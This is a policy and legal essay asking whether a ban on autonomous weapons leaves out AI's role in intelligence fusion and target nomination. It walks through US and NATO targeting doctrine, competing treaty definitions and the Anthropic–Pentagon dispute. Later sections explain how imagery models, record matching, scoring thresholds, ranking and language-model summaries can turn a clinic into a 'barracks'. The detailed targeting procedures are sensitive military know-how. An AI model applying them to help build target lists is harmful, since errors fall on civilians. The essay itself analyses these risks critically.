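# Does a ban on autonomous weapons use miss AI's influence on targeting through intelligence analysis?

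## How a target is chosen and approved

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Most proposed limits on military AI apply to these weapons at the moment of attack. Armed forces also use AI earlier, to merge intelligence and propose targets that a commander then approves. The question is whether a ban on autonomous weapons would leave this earlier and perhaps more decisive influence unrestricted.

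Militaries call the whole process of choosing and attacking a target "targeting". The analysis stage is everything before the commander's decision: collecting, merging and interpreting intelligence, and proposing targets. In the engagement stage, a force releases a weapon and directs it at a target.

Two texts from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the process in detail. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the doctrine for joint targeting, meaning targeting by a force drawn from more than one service. *Target Development Standards* (2016) is the manual for the people who compile the files on targets. NATO's counterpart is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021). The 2016 manual is edition B, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) lists edition D, so a deadline or a voting rule may have changed. The school still teaches the same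 six phases in the same order, in a ten-day course for American and allied staff.

### From an objective to a file

An enemy brigade may, for example, be housing its soldiers in a two-storey block on the edge of a town. The joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, starts the targeting cycle without knowing about the block, by issuing objectives and targeting guidance. The guidance sets out which kinds of target come first, how the force must identify them, what it may do to them, and who may approve them on the commander's behalf. If the objective is to keep the brigade from reinforcing the front, analysts then know what to look for.

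They treat the enemy's ground forces as a system and break it down into components, then into individual places, people and pieces of equipment. They come across the block during this work. They might have a satellite image of trucks outside it, an intercepted call that mentions a street, and an informant's report of men in uniform. Someone has to judge whether all three concern the same building and the same brigade. Intelligence fusion is this process of combining reports from different sensors and sources into one account of what is where.

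Any combatant command, service or supporting agency can then propose the block for development, and analysts open an electronic target folder on it. The folder is a set of linked pages with the block's location and boundaries, a description, its significance to the enemy, the expected result of attacking it, concerns about nearby civilians, and the sources. It also holds a statement of what the block does for the enemy (its "functional characterization" in the manual). *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, an article in *Popular Science*, explains that analysts use the folder to show that a building is an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians.

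The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which people can generally perceive directly or through sensors, from its functional ones, which are "often difficult to discern" and which analysts infer from known facts. A good camera can show that a building has two storeys and a courtyard, but analysts have to infer that soldiers sleep there, and that inference is the reason to attack it.

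A separate reviewer checks whether the folder meets the required standard. If it falls short, the reviewer returns it to the people who made it and explains why. If it passes, the block is added to the candidate target list.

### Vetting, and whether anyone has to do it

Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The commander's staff sends its request to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which works on imagery and maps). Under the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the agencies normally have ten working days, or 48 hours if the staff marks the request as expedited and justifies the urgency. A session should cover about twenty proposed targets. The agencies examine nine elements of each file, including the target's identity,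 location, function and sourcing, and each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain.

Each agency votes within its own discipline, checking the target against the intelligence it produces. If the National Security Agency has no intelligence on the block, it abstains and says so. The vetting rules set no minimum number of concurring votes. However, the staff may not record a missing reply as an abstention, and must tell the commander or the approving officer that the agency did not reply. The reporting rule is sensible because the commander learns more from an agency that looked and found nothing than from one that never answered.

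Vetting is much less likely to catch an error that the agencies share. If all four rely on the same old report that soldiers live in the block, four votes to concur are little better evidence than one.

Vetting is not mandatory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in the 2016 standards that its importance "cannot be overstated", but they allow commanders to forgo it, while advising against this and warning of greater operational risk. In the 2018 doctrine they call vetting "an optional process", which the commander starts for targets that he or she considers at high risk of mischaracterization or that may serve both civilian and military purposes. They argue against requiring it for every target because the agencies lack the capacity and the risky cases would get less attention. The explicit statement that vetting is optional seems clear enough, though some other passages read as though every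 target had been vetted. Even if an agency objects to a target, the commander keeps full authority to attack it.

Reserving vetting for doubtful files is a reasonable response to limited capacity, but it only works if someone doubts the file. A folder that confidently but wrongly describes a building as a barracks, and includes good pictures, could easily never be sent for vetting.

### Validation and the lists

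Target validation checks whether attacking a proposed target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. According to the 2016 standards of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, operations staff and lawyers carry it out. A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the commander or a senior officer with delegated authority (typically the head of operations) decides. The military calls something a target only after that decision.

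In validation, the legal adviser considers whether the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops may use force) allow the force to attack a barracks of this brigade in this place. Whether the block is a barracks is usually the harder question, and it is left to the intelligence agencies during vetting, if anyone asks them. A lawyer can query the folder, and validators can read the agencies' recorded votes and comments, but the lawyer's job is to apply the rules to a description that other people wrote.

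A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if there are limits on how or when the force may attack it. Restrictions range from a ban on cluster munitions to a ban on any attack, but a restricted target is still officially a valid military target.

The no-strike list names places protected from attack, such as schools and hospitals, and the Joint Chiefs insist that it is not a target list. A place can lose this protection. One of the manual's examples is a school that the enemy uses as a barracks, which may become a lawful target. The no-strike list is not an independent safeguard against mistakes about what a building is for, because it relies on the same kind of analysis as the target list. A school that no analyst has recognised as a school will not be on it.

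Target files also go out of date, so each joint force decides how recent the intelligence on its listed targets must be. A target whose file passes that limit comes off the list and should go through vetting and validation again. Before then, staff should update the file continually but send it back for vetting only if they observe a significant change in what the target does. Outside a crisis, the default is to check target graphics (the annotated images in the folder) every five years, or sooner if other rules or operational needs require it. In a crisis, staff should recheck the relevant graphics as fast as they can before operations begin. If the soldiers move out of the block and a clinic moves in, the file won't reflect the change until somebody notices it.

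### From the list to the strike

The joint target list and the restricted list together form what the Joint Chiefs call a "menu". The air, land and maritime components pick from it the targets they want attacked in a given period. This is target nomination, the formal proposal that a person, object or place be put on a list for attack. (American staff also use "nomination" for the much earlier proposal that analysts open a folder.) Staff merge the nominations into one ranked draft, in which our block might be forty-third of sixty, and draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out.

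In the capabilities analysis phase, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it, specialists also study the block's weak points, match weapons to them, discard infeasible options, and estimate the effects, including collateral damage. To estimate collateral damage for a building, analysts must record the nearest civilian object within a set radius, with its distance and direction. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. But the method mainly concerns what lies around the target, so it is poorly suited to revealing that the block itself is, for example, a clinic.

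The commander then approves the ranked list, rejects it, or approves it with changes. The commander receives much less information than the target folders contain. Component staff condense each folder into a target brief because the folders are too bulky for planners to work with. Planners build a recommended plan from the briefs, and the joint force commander normally hears a summary of that plan. The commander can ask for more, but with dozens of entries on the list, most will get very little of anyone's time at this level.

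The unit that will carry out the strike receives a tasking order. At least in principle, it also has direct access to detailed information on the target and to the reasoning of the people who nominated it, which is more than the commander saw. Before the attack, the force must confirm that it has identified the target and check that the target is accurately located and still serves the objectives. These checks can stop a strike, but for planned targets the Joint Chiefs describe the steps at this point as ones that "simply confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions", with changes or cancellation in some cases. A pilot can confirm that this is the block in the photograph, and may see children in the courtyard and turn back, but usually cannot rework the inference about who sleeps inside while in the air.

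After the strike, analysts assess the physical damage, whether the enemy can still use the block, whether the weapon performed as expected, what harm came to civilians nearby, and whether to attack again. They may discover only at this stage that the target was mischaracterized, too late to protect the people in the building.

### Targets that appear during operations

All of this is deliberate targeting, in which the force plans its attacks from lists. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become reachable, during current operations, usually within the next 24 hours. Some are already on a list but not in the day's plan, while others were previously unknown. Suppose a drone crew sees armed men unloading crates at a second building, one with no folder. The force then follows six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It uses sensors to detect the activity, confirm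 what and where it is, and keep watch. Staff validate the target, check restrictions and the no-strike list, pick a weapon and obtain approval. The strike and a first assessment follow.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the same general diligence here as in deliberate targeting, but accept that analysts may describe the target in less detail. The sequence has no separate step for vetting, and the usual vetting timetable hardly fits, since even an expedited request gives the agencies 48 hours, though they can answer faster if the commander needs it. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, it can find and fix the target almost at once, and approval takes much less time. Commanders also make some decisions in advance. For example, they may designate mobile missile launchers as time-sensitive targets that the force should attack wherever it finds them, so a person judges the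 category before anyone has seen the particular launcher.

Analysis and engagement therefore become harder to separate when there is less time. In deliberate targeting, several offices may handle the block's file before anyone takes off. In dynamic targeting, a few people may analyze and approve the target in one sitting and keep fewer written records.

### The argument under test

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers findings or recommendations to a person who decides. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that these systems are now used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They draw on reports about the Israeli military's use of such systems since October 2023. They challenge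 the common view that this software is harmless because a person still makes the decision, and urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the same complaint about American policy in a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. Yet they write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, an analyst asks a system for targets and gets a ranked list, with confidence levels, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each entry. The analyst picks one and asks for strike options, which the system also supplies. A single piece of software would handle many of the steps that the block went through between the first satellite image and the commander's briefing.

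Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The analysis stage fixes which attacks a commander considers.
2. The people who approve attacks seldom correct what the analysis stage gives them.
3. Grave targeting errors often begin at the analysis stage.
4. A ban on autonomous attack does not apply at the analysis stage.

The conclusion is that such a ban misses decisive AI influence on who and what gets attacked.

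The targeting cycle supports the first premise well. A commander working from lists chooses among targets that analysts put there, and the Joint Chiefs want all but wholly unexpected targets to come from deliberate targeting. But "fixes" is a little too strong, because the commander gives guidance before analysts prepare any target folder. A commander who ranks ammunition depots above barracks, for example, has already shaped the list.

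The second premise is an empirical claim about behaviour, so doctrine cannot settle it. Under the procedure, a reviewer can return a bad file, an agency can vote against it, a lawyer can object, a commander can strike it out, and a crew can break off the attack. But the procedure also suggests that most of these people take the building's function as given, and that the one check designed to question it is optional. The argument depends heavily on how often they catch errors anyway, because if approvers reliably caught bad targets, it would matter much less where the targets came from.

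Some support for the third premise comes from writing that is not about AI. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of war), Voss says that intelligence bears on three legal decisions: whether a potential target is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, and which precautions to take. If the intelligence is wrong, all three decisions can be wrong even when everyone follows the rules. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) highlights the Joint Chiefs' warning, printed in bold, that careless target development can in extreme cases have "negative strategic repercussions". This makes it plausible that grave errors start in the analysis, but only evidence from actual strikes could show whether they often do.

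The fourth premise depends on the wording of particular rules. Rosen and Anderson-Samways are probably right about Directive 3000.09, but the directive is a national policy that does not ban autonomous weapons, so it is not representative of every proposed treaty.

The argument as stated also lacks a premise it needs to reach a conclusion about AI, which is that AI does enough of the analysis to change which targets the analysis produces. The first three premises would be just as true of an army that did all its analysis with paper maps. Systems such as Palantir's Maven Smart System make the missing premise believable, but how much they change the targets is a separate question from whether the analysis stage matters.

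The word "misses" needs care as well, because people use it for at least three claims of very different strength.

The weakest conclusion is that a ban on autonomous weapons does not cover the analysis stage. The fourth premise is enough to support it. Someone can accept this conclusion and still support a ban, just as they can support a law against drunk driving that does not cover worn brakes.

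A stronger claim is that the ban fails its purpose. Whether that is true depends on the purpose. If it is to ensure that no machine attacks a person without a human decision, the ban can succeed completely even if software writes every target list. If it is to keep human judgement in real control of killing, or to reduce the number of people killed by mistake, the first three premises count against the ban, which could be fully obeyed and still achieve much less than its supporters hoped.

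The four premises do not come close to supporting the strongest claim, that the ban is worthless. They describe an influence that the ban does not restrict, and do not cover what would happen at the engagement stage without a ban. Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not draw this conclusion either. They propose extending the Pentagon's directive to decision-support systems, which would make little sense if they thought rules on autonomous weapons were useless.

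## What a ban on autonomous weapons use covers

No treaty bans autonomous weapons yet, so what a ban would cover depends on which definition governments choose. The Pentagon has one in its policy, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has another, and diplomats in Geneva have spent three years drafting a third. AI companies also limit what military customers may do with their products, and in 2026 one of these limits led to a court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

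### The definitions

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) still quotes this wording from the January 2023 text. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update on the grounds that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so the Pentagon had probably not rewritten its definitions by then.

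The ICRC's 2026 definition is almost the same, covering weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". The ICRC wants binding international rules to restrict and regulate these weapons, and holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". That aim is much broader than the definition, because a commander who approves whatever a computer proposes has arguably lost meaningful control over force even if no autonomous weapon is involved.

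The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member countries make decisions by consensus. A group of government experts worked from a draft known as the rolling text, which the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The June 2026 version defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and connected technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention" by its operator.

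Under a subclause, a system still counts as autonomous even if someone has already programmed in a set of potential targets or the features that identify them, but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" for it.

The phrase "group of targets" could have left a large loophole, since all the enemy radars in a valley are a group of sorts. Shortly before the experts adopted their report in September, the chair explained how he read it, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He said a specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the system only a category, and it works out which objects in that category to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon. He added that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers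 intended. The wording was still changing in that last week, but the verbs identify, select and engage seem to have survived. In another United Nations transcript, Nigeria's delegate supported the paragraph as one about a system's capacity to do those three things to targets.

The August 2024 draft of the rolling text came closer to covering the analysis stage. It covered systems that identify, select and engage targets, and also systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks". Software that proposes targets could well fit that description. The chair dropped the phrase from the next version, in November 2024, and it does not appear in the characterizations Sari quotes from later drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 version, again starts its definition from a combination of weapons and technology that carries out the attack.

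### Where the talks stand

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch presented it the following week, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Besides the definition, the report affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons, requires human judgement and control over them, and sets out measures on risk and accountability. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions.

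In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, nevertheless calls the text a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states backed the draft as a basis for negotiating. A year earlier, 42 had signed a joint statement to that effect. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), however, quotes a Geneva funding group that names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents.

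The convention's review conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday the 21st. Its members agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thoni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and that everyone had settled on "elaborate". *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the legal news service Jurist, attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

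The process has a timetable, but there is no commitment that it will end in binding law. Thoni expects the process to separate weapons that the law of war forbids from those it allows under regulation. An eventual agreement would therefore probably ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions on others.

Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, protested after the conference that "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle" was already on the battlefield. Much of the AI in the targeting cycle is software for analysts, which falls outside the experts' definition. The ban as drafted would therefore mostly not cover AI in the targeting cycle, even though a leading campaigner for the ban counts it as autonomous weapons technology.

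### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American military users got access to Anthropic's AI model, Claude, largely through the data company Palantir, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System. Anthropic objected to the use of its products for mass surveillance inside the United States and for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the department set its own terms for using the technology.

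The Pentagon's position rests on the reasonable principle that elected governments and the law, rather than suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But its demand for "all lawful purposes" was broad. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor any treaty bans autonomous weapons, so the phrase would cover at least some of them.

The two sides disagreed much less about the analysis stage. In a June 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took questions about Claude's reported role in American targeting systems. He said the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have violated its red lines. This is unusually direct evidence that a ban on autonomous attack does not apply at the analysis stage. Anthropic lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million because it refused to drop its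 limits, yet it regarded help with preparing a strike as permitted, even if the strike hit a school.

When Anthropic would not give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a "supply chain risk", which would have forced military contractors to cut ties with the company. Anthropic sued in March, and that month Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction. She wrote that the department's own records showed it had acted because of the company's "hostile manner through the press", and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August she ruled the blacklisting illegal.

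The government did better in the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to lift a related designation under a 2018 procurement law. The court reasoned that lifting it would make the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" in the middle of a war. The order is not final. The quoted reasoning in both courts concerns how the government may treat a supplier and gives little guidance on where to limit military AI.

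Anthropic's court victories did not restore its business with the Pentagon. In September the Pentagon said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from Maven.

OpenAI reached its own agreement hours before the United States went to war with Iran, reportedly without the constraints that Anthropic had sought. If that is right, the main limits on military use of OpenAI's models are the law and the Pentagon's own policy, including Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon has also contracted Google and xAI to supply models for its GenAI.mil platform. A company's restrictions apply only to its own products, so a customer with several suppliers can switch to another.

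### What it means to select a target

All three definitions use the word "select", but Sari finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. It is therefore unclear whether software has selected targets if it goes through a month of satellite images and intercepted calls, finds forty buildings where an enemy brigade may be sleeping, and ranks them.

In the ordinary sense of "select", the software has done much of the selecting, because it started with every building in the district and ended with forty. Military doctrine supports this broad reading. Sari describes NATO's targeting cycle as a series of filters that each shrink the pool of candidates, and treats even adding a building to the candidate list as a choice to take it forward and leave others behind. On this reading, the software, the analysts, the lawyers and the commander all do part of the selecting.

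On a narrow reading, selecting a target means only deciding to commit to one that someone or something has already found and described. Sari points to a provision of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, under which attackers choose among objects already known to be military objectives. On this reading, the software identifies the forty buildings and the commander selects from them.

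Negotiators have gone back and forth:

- In 2015 the ICRC defined selecting so that it included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target.
- In 2019 the expert group listed identification, selection "or" engagement as separate functions.
- In May 2025 the chair cut the draft to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting includes identifying.
- In December 2025 "identify" came back, because some delegations saw it as a distinct phase of targeting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that the chair added the clause on human preparation at the same time.

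"Identify" is not much clearer. Sari counts five meanings of the word in the talks, from a sensor detecting that something is there to a lawyer classifying it as a military objective.

A very narrow reading of "select" could exclude even some weapons from the definition. In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, detects targets within parameters set by its controller but cannot both detect and select them by its own reasoning. If selecting requires that kind of reasoning, a weapon that picks among the objects in front of it might not count as selecting targets.

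The word joining the verbs also matters. If a system must identify, select *and* engage on its own, fewer systems qualify, and homing missiles that armies already use lawfully fall outside the definition. Other delegations fear a loophole, because a force could take a system outside the definition by assigning any one of the three functions to a person, even one who only rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. Sari thinks the worry is valid. He proposes returning to "select and engage", reading "select" broadly, and then looking at how people and the machine actually divide the work.

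Reading "select" broadly would help cover some weapons, but not software that only lists targets. Such software does select targets, at least in part, but an autonomous weapon must also engage them. Sari excludes decision-support systems from the definition because at least one human decision comes between their output and any physical effect. He cites a 2026 doctoral thesis by Mustafa Can Sati for a different view.

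The ambiguity of "selecting" causes more trouble when the word is applied to people. Under both the directive and the Geneva text, a weapon falls outside the definition if a person has selected or determined its target. If selecting means giving final approval, anyone who approves a target has selected it. If it means the whole process of narrowing down the possible targets, a person who only approves the result has done little of the selecting.

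The Geneva definition could cover analysis software in one way, because it includes weapons together with "functionally integrated" technology. Sari notes that the autonomous functions may be in either part. If headquarters software found a building and sent a drone to attack it without human approval, the software and the drone would together form an autonomous weapon. If an officer has to press a button first, the same software becomes a decision-support system, and much then depends on what the officer does before pressing it.

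### Four cases

The table shows which of four ways of using AI in an attack fall under each definition or restriction. "Covered" means only that the definition or restriction applies, not that the use is banned.

| Case | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC definition | Geneva text | Anthropic's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loitering munition picks its own target | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered if it uses Claude |
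| A missile flies to coordinates that a human approved from a machine's list | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Apparently not covered |
| A commander approves a ranked list in bulk | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered unless the software also directs the weapons, and arguable then | Apparently not covered |
| A human approves each item after a brief look | Not covered | Not covered on its wording | Not covered on its wording | Apparently not covered |

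The Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, flies over an area that its operators have chosen and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of hostile ones and attacks a match without further confirmation. Its operators know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one. A lawyer might argue, at a stretch, that "hostile radars in this area" counts under the directive as a specific target group that an operator selected. The chair's reading rules out that argument in Geneva because the operators have supplied only a category.

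The Harpy also raises a legal problem, which helps explain why negotiators care about this kind of weapon. Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The ICRC suggests that the operator must complete this check before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty concerns the particular object attacked, which is still unknown at launch.

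In the earlier example of the two-storey block from the targeting cycle, software reports that a brigade sleeps there, a commander approves the strike, and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates. Sari observes that such a missile cannot select targets. None of the definitions applies, because a person determined the specific target.

If the block is really a clinic, the missile will work as intended and hit the clinic. The mistake came from the software and the people who believed it, and no one would have violated a ban on autonomous weapons. Of the four cases, this one best illustrates the argument against the ban.

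The definition is harder to apply to a munition that can find its own targets but is assigned, on this mission, to hit the block. The chair said that what matters is what a system is capable of, which suggests that the definition covers the munition. The clause on specific targets suggests that it doesn't. The chair also said that negotiators should read the two parts together. Most likely, the munition falls outside the definition on this mission but would fall within it on a mission where it finds its own target.

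Suppose the software ranks sixty buildings and the commander approves them all with one signature. If crews then send a separate missile to each building, this is the previous case repeated sixty times. No single system has both selected and engaged a target without a human in between.

The case is less clear if the software sends out the drones itself once the commander has signed. Sixty named buildings are a specific group, which suggests that the Geneva text excludes the system. However, the chair spoke of targets that the personnel "have themselves determined", and his example was a formation they had identified. A commander who signs a list that a computer compiled has accepted a group of targets, but it is debatable whether he or she has determined it. A state that wanted to use such a system would certainly say that the commander had.

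The answer changes if the commander approves a rule instead of a list, for example "any building that the system rates as a barracks with more than 90 per cent confidence". The rule defines a category, and the system decides which buildings belong to it. If the software also directs the weapons, the system and weapons together are an autonomous weapon under the chair's reading. An army could avoid this classification fairly easily by printing the list of buildings first and having somebody sign it.

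An officer may open each entry, glance at the picture and the confidence score, and approve it. This counts as human intervention under the wording of the definitions, because none of them sets a minimum for how long the officer must look, what the officer must be shown, or how often the officer should reject entries.

The experts' report calls for human judgement and control, but only over autonomous weapons. If a person hastily approves what a system proposes, the system no longer counts as autonomous, so the requirement probably doesn't apply to it. This is awkward because the less autonomous weapon is subject to the weaker rule, even if the person contributes almost nothing.

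The older duty to verify targets still applies, because it binds the people who plan or decide on any attack, whatever software they use. Sari divides it into gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, characterizing the target in law, and establishing which particular person or object it is. The first two tasks belong to the analysis stage, and judges have reviewed that work after an attack. When the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried General Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, it asked whether any credible intelligence had supported treating the place as a military target, and found none. An officer who approves a strike after a few seconds, when a proper check was feasible, may well be breaching this duty, even though no definition of an autonomous weapon would cover the officer's action.

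## What AI does in intelligence fusion and target nomination

Before an officer opens an entry on a list of proposed targets, software may have found objects in imagery, matched records that seem to concern the same person or place, scored how likely each is to be military, ranked the results, and written a summary or proposed a way to attack. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to calling all of this "AI" because each kind of system fails in its own way. For example, a face-recognition program may confuse two men who look alike, while a program that summarises intercepted speech may mistake a harmless local expression for a threat.

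Each job also starts from whatever the earlier ones produced. Suppose again that the two-storey block is a clinic and not a barracks.

### Finding objects in imagery

A computer-vision model learns from pictures in which people have labelled objects, then marks similar objects in new pictures. This is hard with satellite images. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), compared the task with an airport face scanner. A traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the scanner's picture, while an object the NGA needs to identify fills about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image, and its owner may well be hiding it.

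The analyst sees a box around each object that the model has found, and few people will look closely at the areas without boxes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who used to direct analysis at the NGA, wants machines to look first by default and staff to justify any manual scanning. She is probably right that nobody can keep up otherwise, but analysts will then tend to miss whatever the model misses. At the clinic, the model might box three delivery vans as military trucks and leave the queue of patients unmarked, because nobody trained it to find queues.

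Targeting also needs finer distinctions than ordinary analysis. Pierson notes that someone writing a report often needs to know only that a vehicle is a tank, while someone planning an attack may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90. Models go out of date as an enemy modifies equipment or uses deception, so developers have to keep retraining them. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

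If nobody corrects the label on the vans, the next program receives "three military trucks" with a time and coordinates. It may also receive a confidence score, but Pierson finds little doctrine on how to handle such scores or on how errors carry into finished analysis. She argues for fielding computer vision faster and says the United States already has plenty of oversight, so she has little reason to exaggerate this gap.

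### Matching records

According to CSIS, the Maven system at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. To fuse them, software must match related records, such as a sighting of trucks, a call that mentions a street and an informant's report.

Whitworth likes to see several sources overlap before he trusts an identification. That is a good rule as long as the records concern the same place and come from separate observations. If a caller meant a street of the same name in the next town, a false match makes an irrelevant call look like corroboration, even if the recording and translation are perfect.

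Matching records to people is no easier. If a fighter gives his old phone to his brother, years of the fighter's calls remain linked to that device. A program that links each phone to a single person will attribute those calls to the brother, and its inferences about the brother will then be based on accurate records of someone else.

The user may see one profile or one marker on a map, with three sources attached. The screen is much less likely to show the other matches that the program rejected, or how narrowly it rejected them.

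### Scoring, and who sets the threshold

To build a program that scores people, developers give it records of known fighters, and it learns which features those records share. It then scores everyone else by how closely their records resemble the fighters'. A fighter's brother or doctor may have records much like his, since they phone the same people.

Someone has to choose a minimum score to turn the scores into a list. To illustrate the effect of that threshold with invented numbers, suppose a district has 100,000 men, of whom 2,000 are fighters.

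| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters listed | 1,800 (90% of 2,000) | 1,900 (95% of 2,000) |
| Other men listed | 980 (1% of 98,000) | 4,900 (5% of 98,000) |
| Total listed | 2,780 | 6,800 |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 35% | 72% |

If a classifier finds 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, more than a third of the men on its list are not fighters, even though it classifies 98.8 per cent of the 100,000 men correctly. This is because non-fighters make up such a large group that 1 per cent of them is still a lot of people. Loosening the threshold to find another 100 fighters also adds 3,920 other men to the list, or about 39 for each extra fighter.

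The result depends heavily on how rare fighters are. If 20,000 of the 100,000 men were fighters, the stricter setting would list 18,800 people, only 4 per cent of them wrongly. An error rate that developers measured among men already under suspicion could therefore be badly misleading when the army applies the program to a whole population.

An officer who opens one entry sees a name, a score and perhaps the features behind it. The entry doesn't show that 72 per cent of the list is wrong, and in wartime perhaps nobody knows that figure, because it depends on how many fighters there are. The score is not necessarily a probability, so 87 out of 100 may not mean an 87 per cent chance that the person is a fighter.

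Whoever sets the threshold has made a targeting decision. Moving it from strict to loose adds 4,020 men to the list, and the person who moves it doesn't have to review any of them. A defender of the system could fairly call them only people to investigate, provided somebody does investigate them. At an hour per name, the shorter list would occupy 35 analysts for two 40-hour weeks, and the longer one would occupy 85. If the staff stays the same size, a longer list leaves less time for each name, so the threshold also affects how good the later checks can be.

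### Ranking

When a target list has thousands of entries and reviewers have limited time, its order largely determines which entries they look at. Designers have to choose how to sort it. Sorting by score ranks people higher if the army has collected a lot of data on them, while sorting by ease of attack ranks people higher if they sleep at home. A commander who looks only at the top sixty never sees the rest, and can't tell from the order alone whether the first entry is a strong case or the best of a weak batch.

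Ranking also tends to put mistakes near the top of the list. If a hundred buildings are about equally likely to be barracks, some will score too high by accident and others too low, and those that score too high will rank first. The clinic, with its misread vans and misplaced phone call, could easily rank above a real barracks whose soldiers keep their trucks under cover.

### Summaries and plans of attack

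Large language models can turn the records into prose and answer questions about them. CSIS describes tools in Maven that let users analyse uploaded documents and consult interactive assistants. Anthropic's Claude was the underlying model until the Pentagon removed it. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. Intentions are much less directly observable than objects such as trucks. In September 2025 Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders entirely machine-generated intelligence.

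The summary for the clinic might read "probable brigade accommodation, supported by imagery, signals and an informant". This matches the records but omits that the truck label was doubtful and that the caller never named a building. Analysts also omit details from target briefs, but a commander can usually ask them what they left out.

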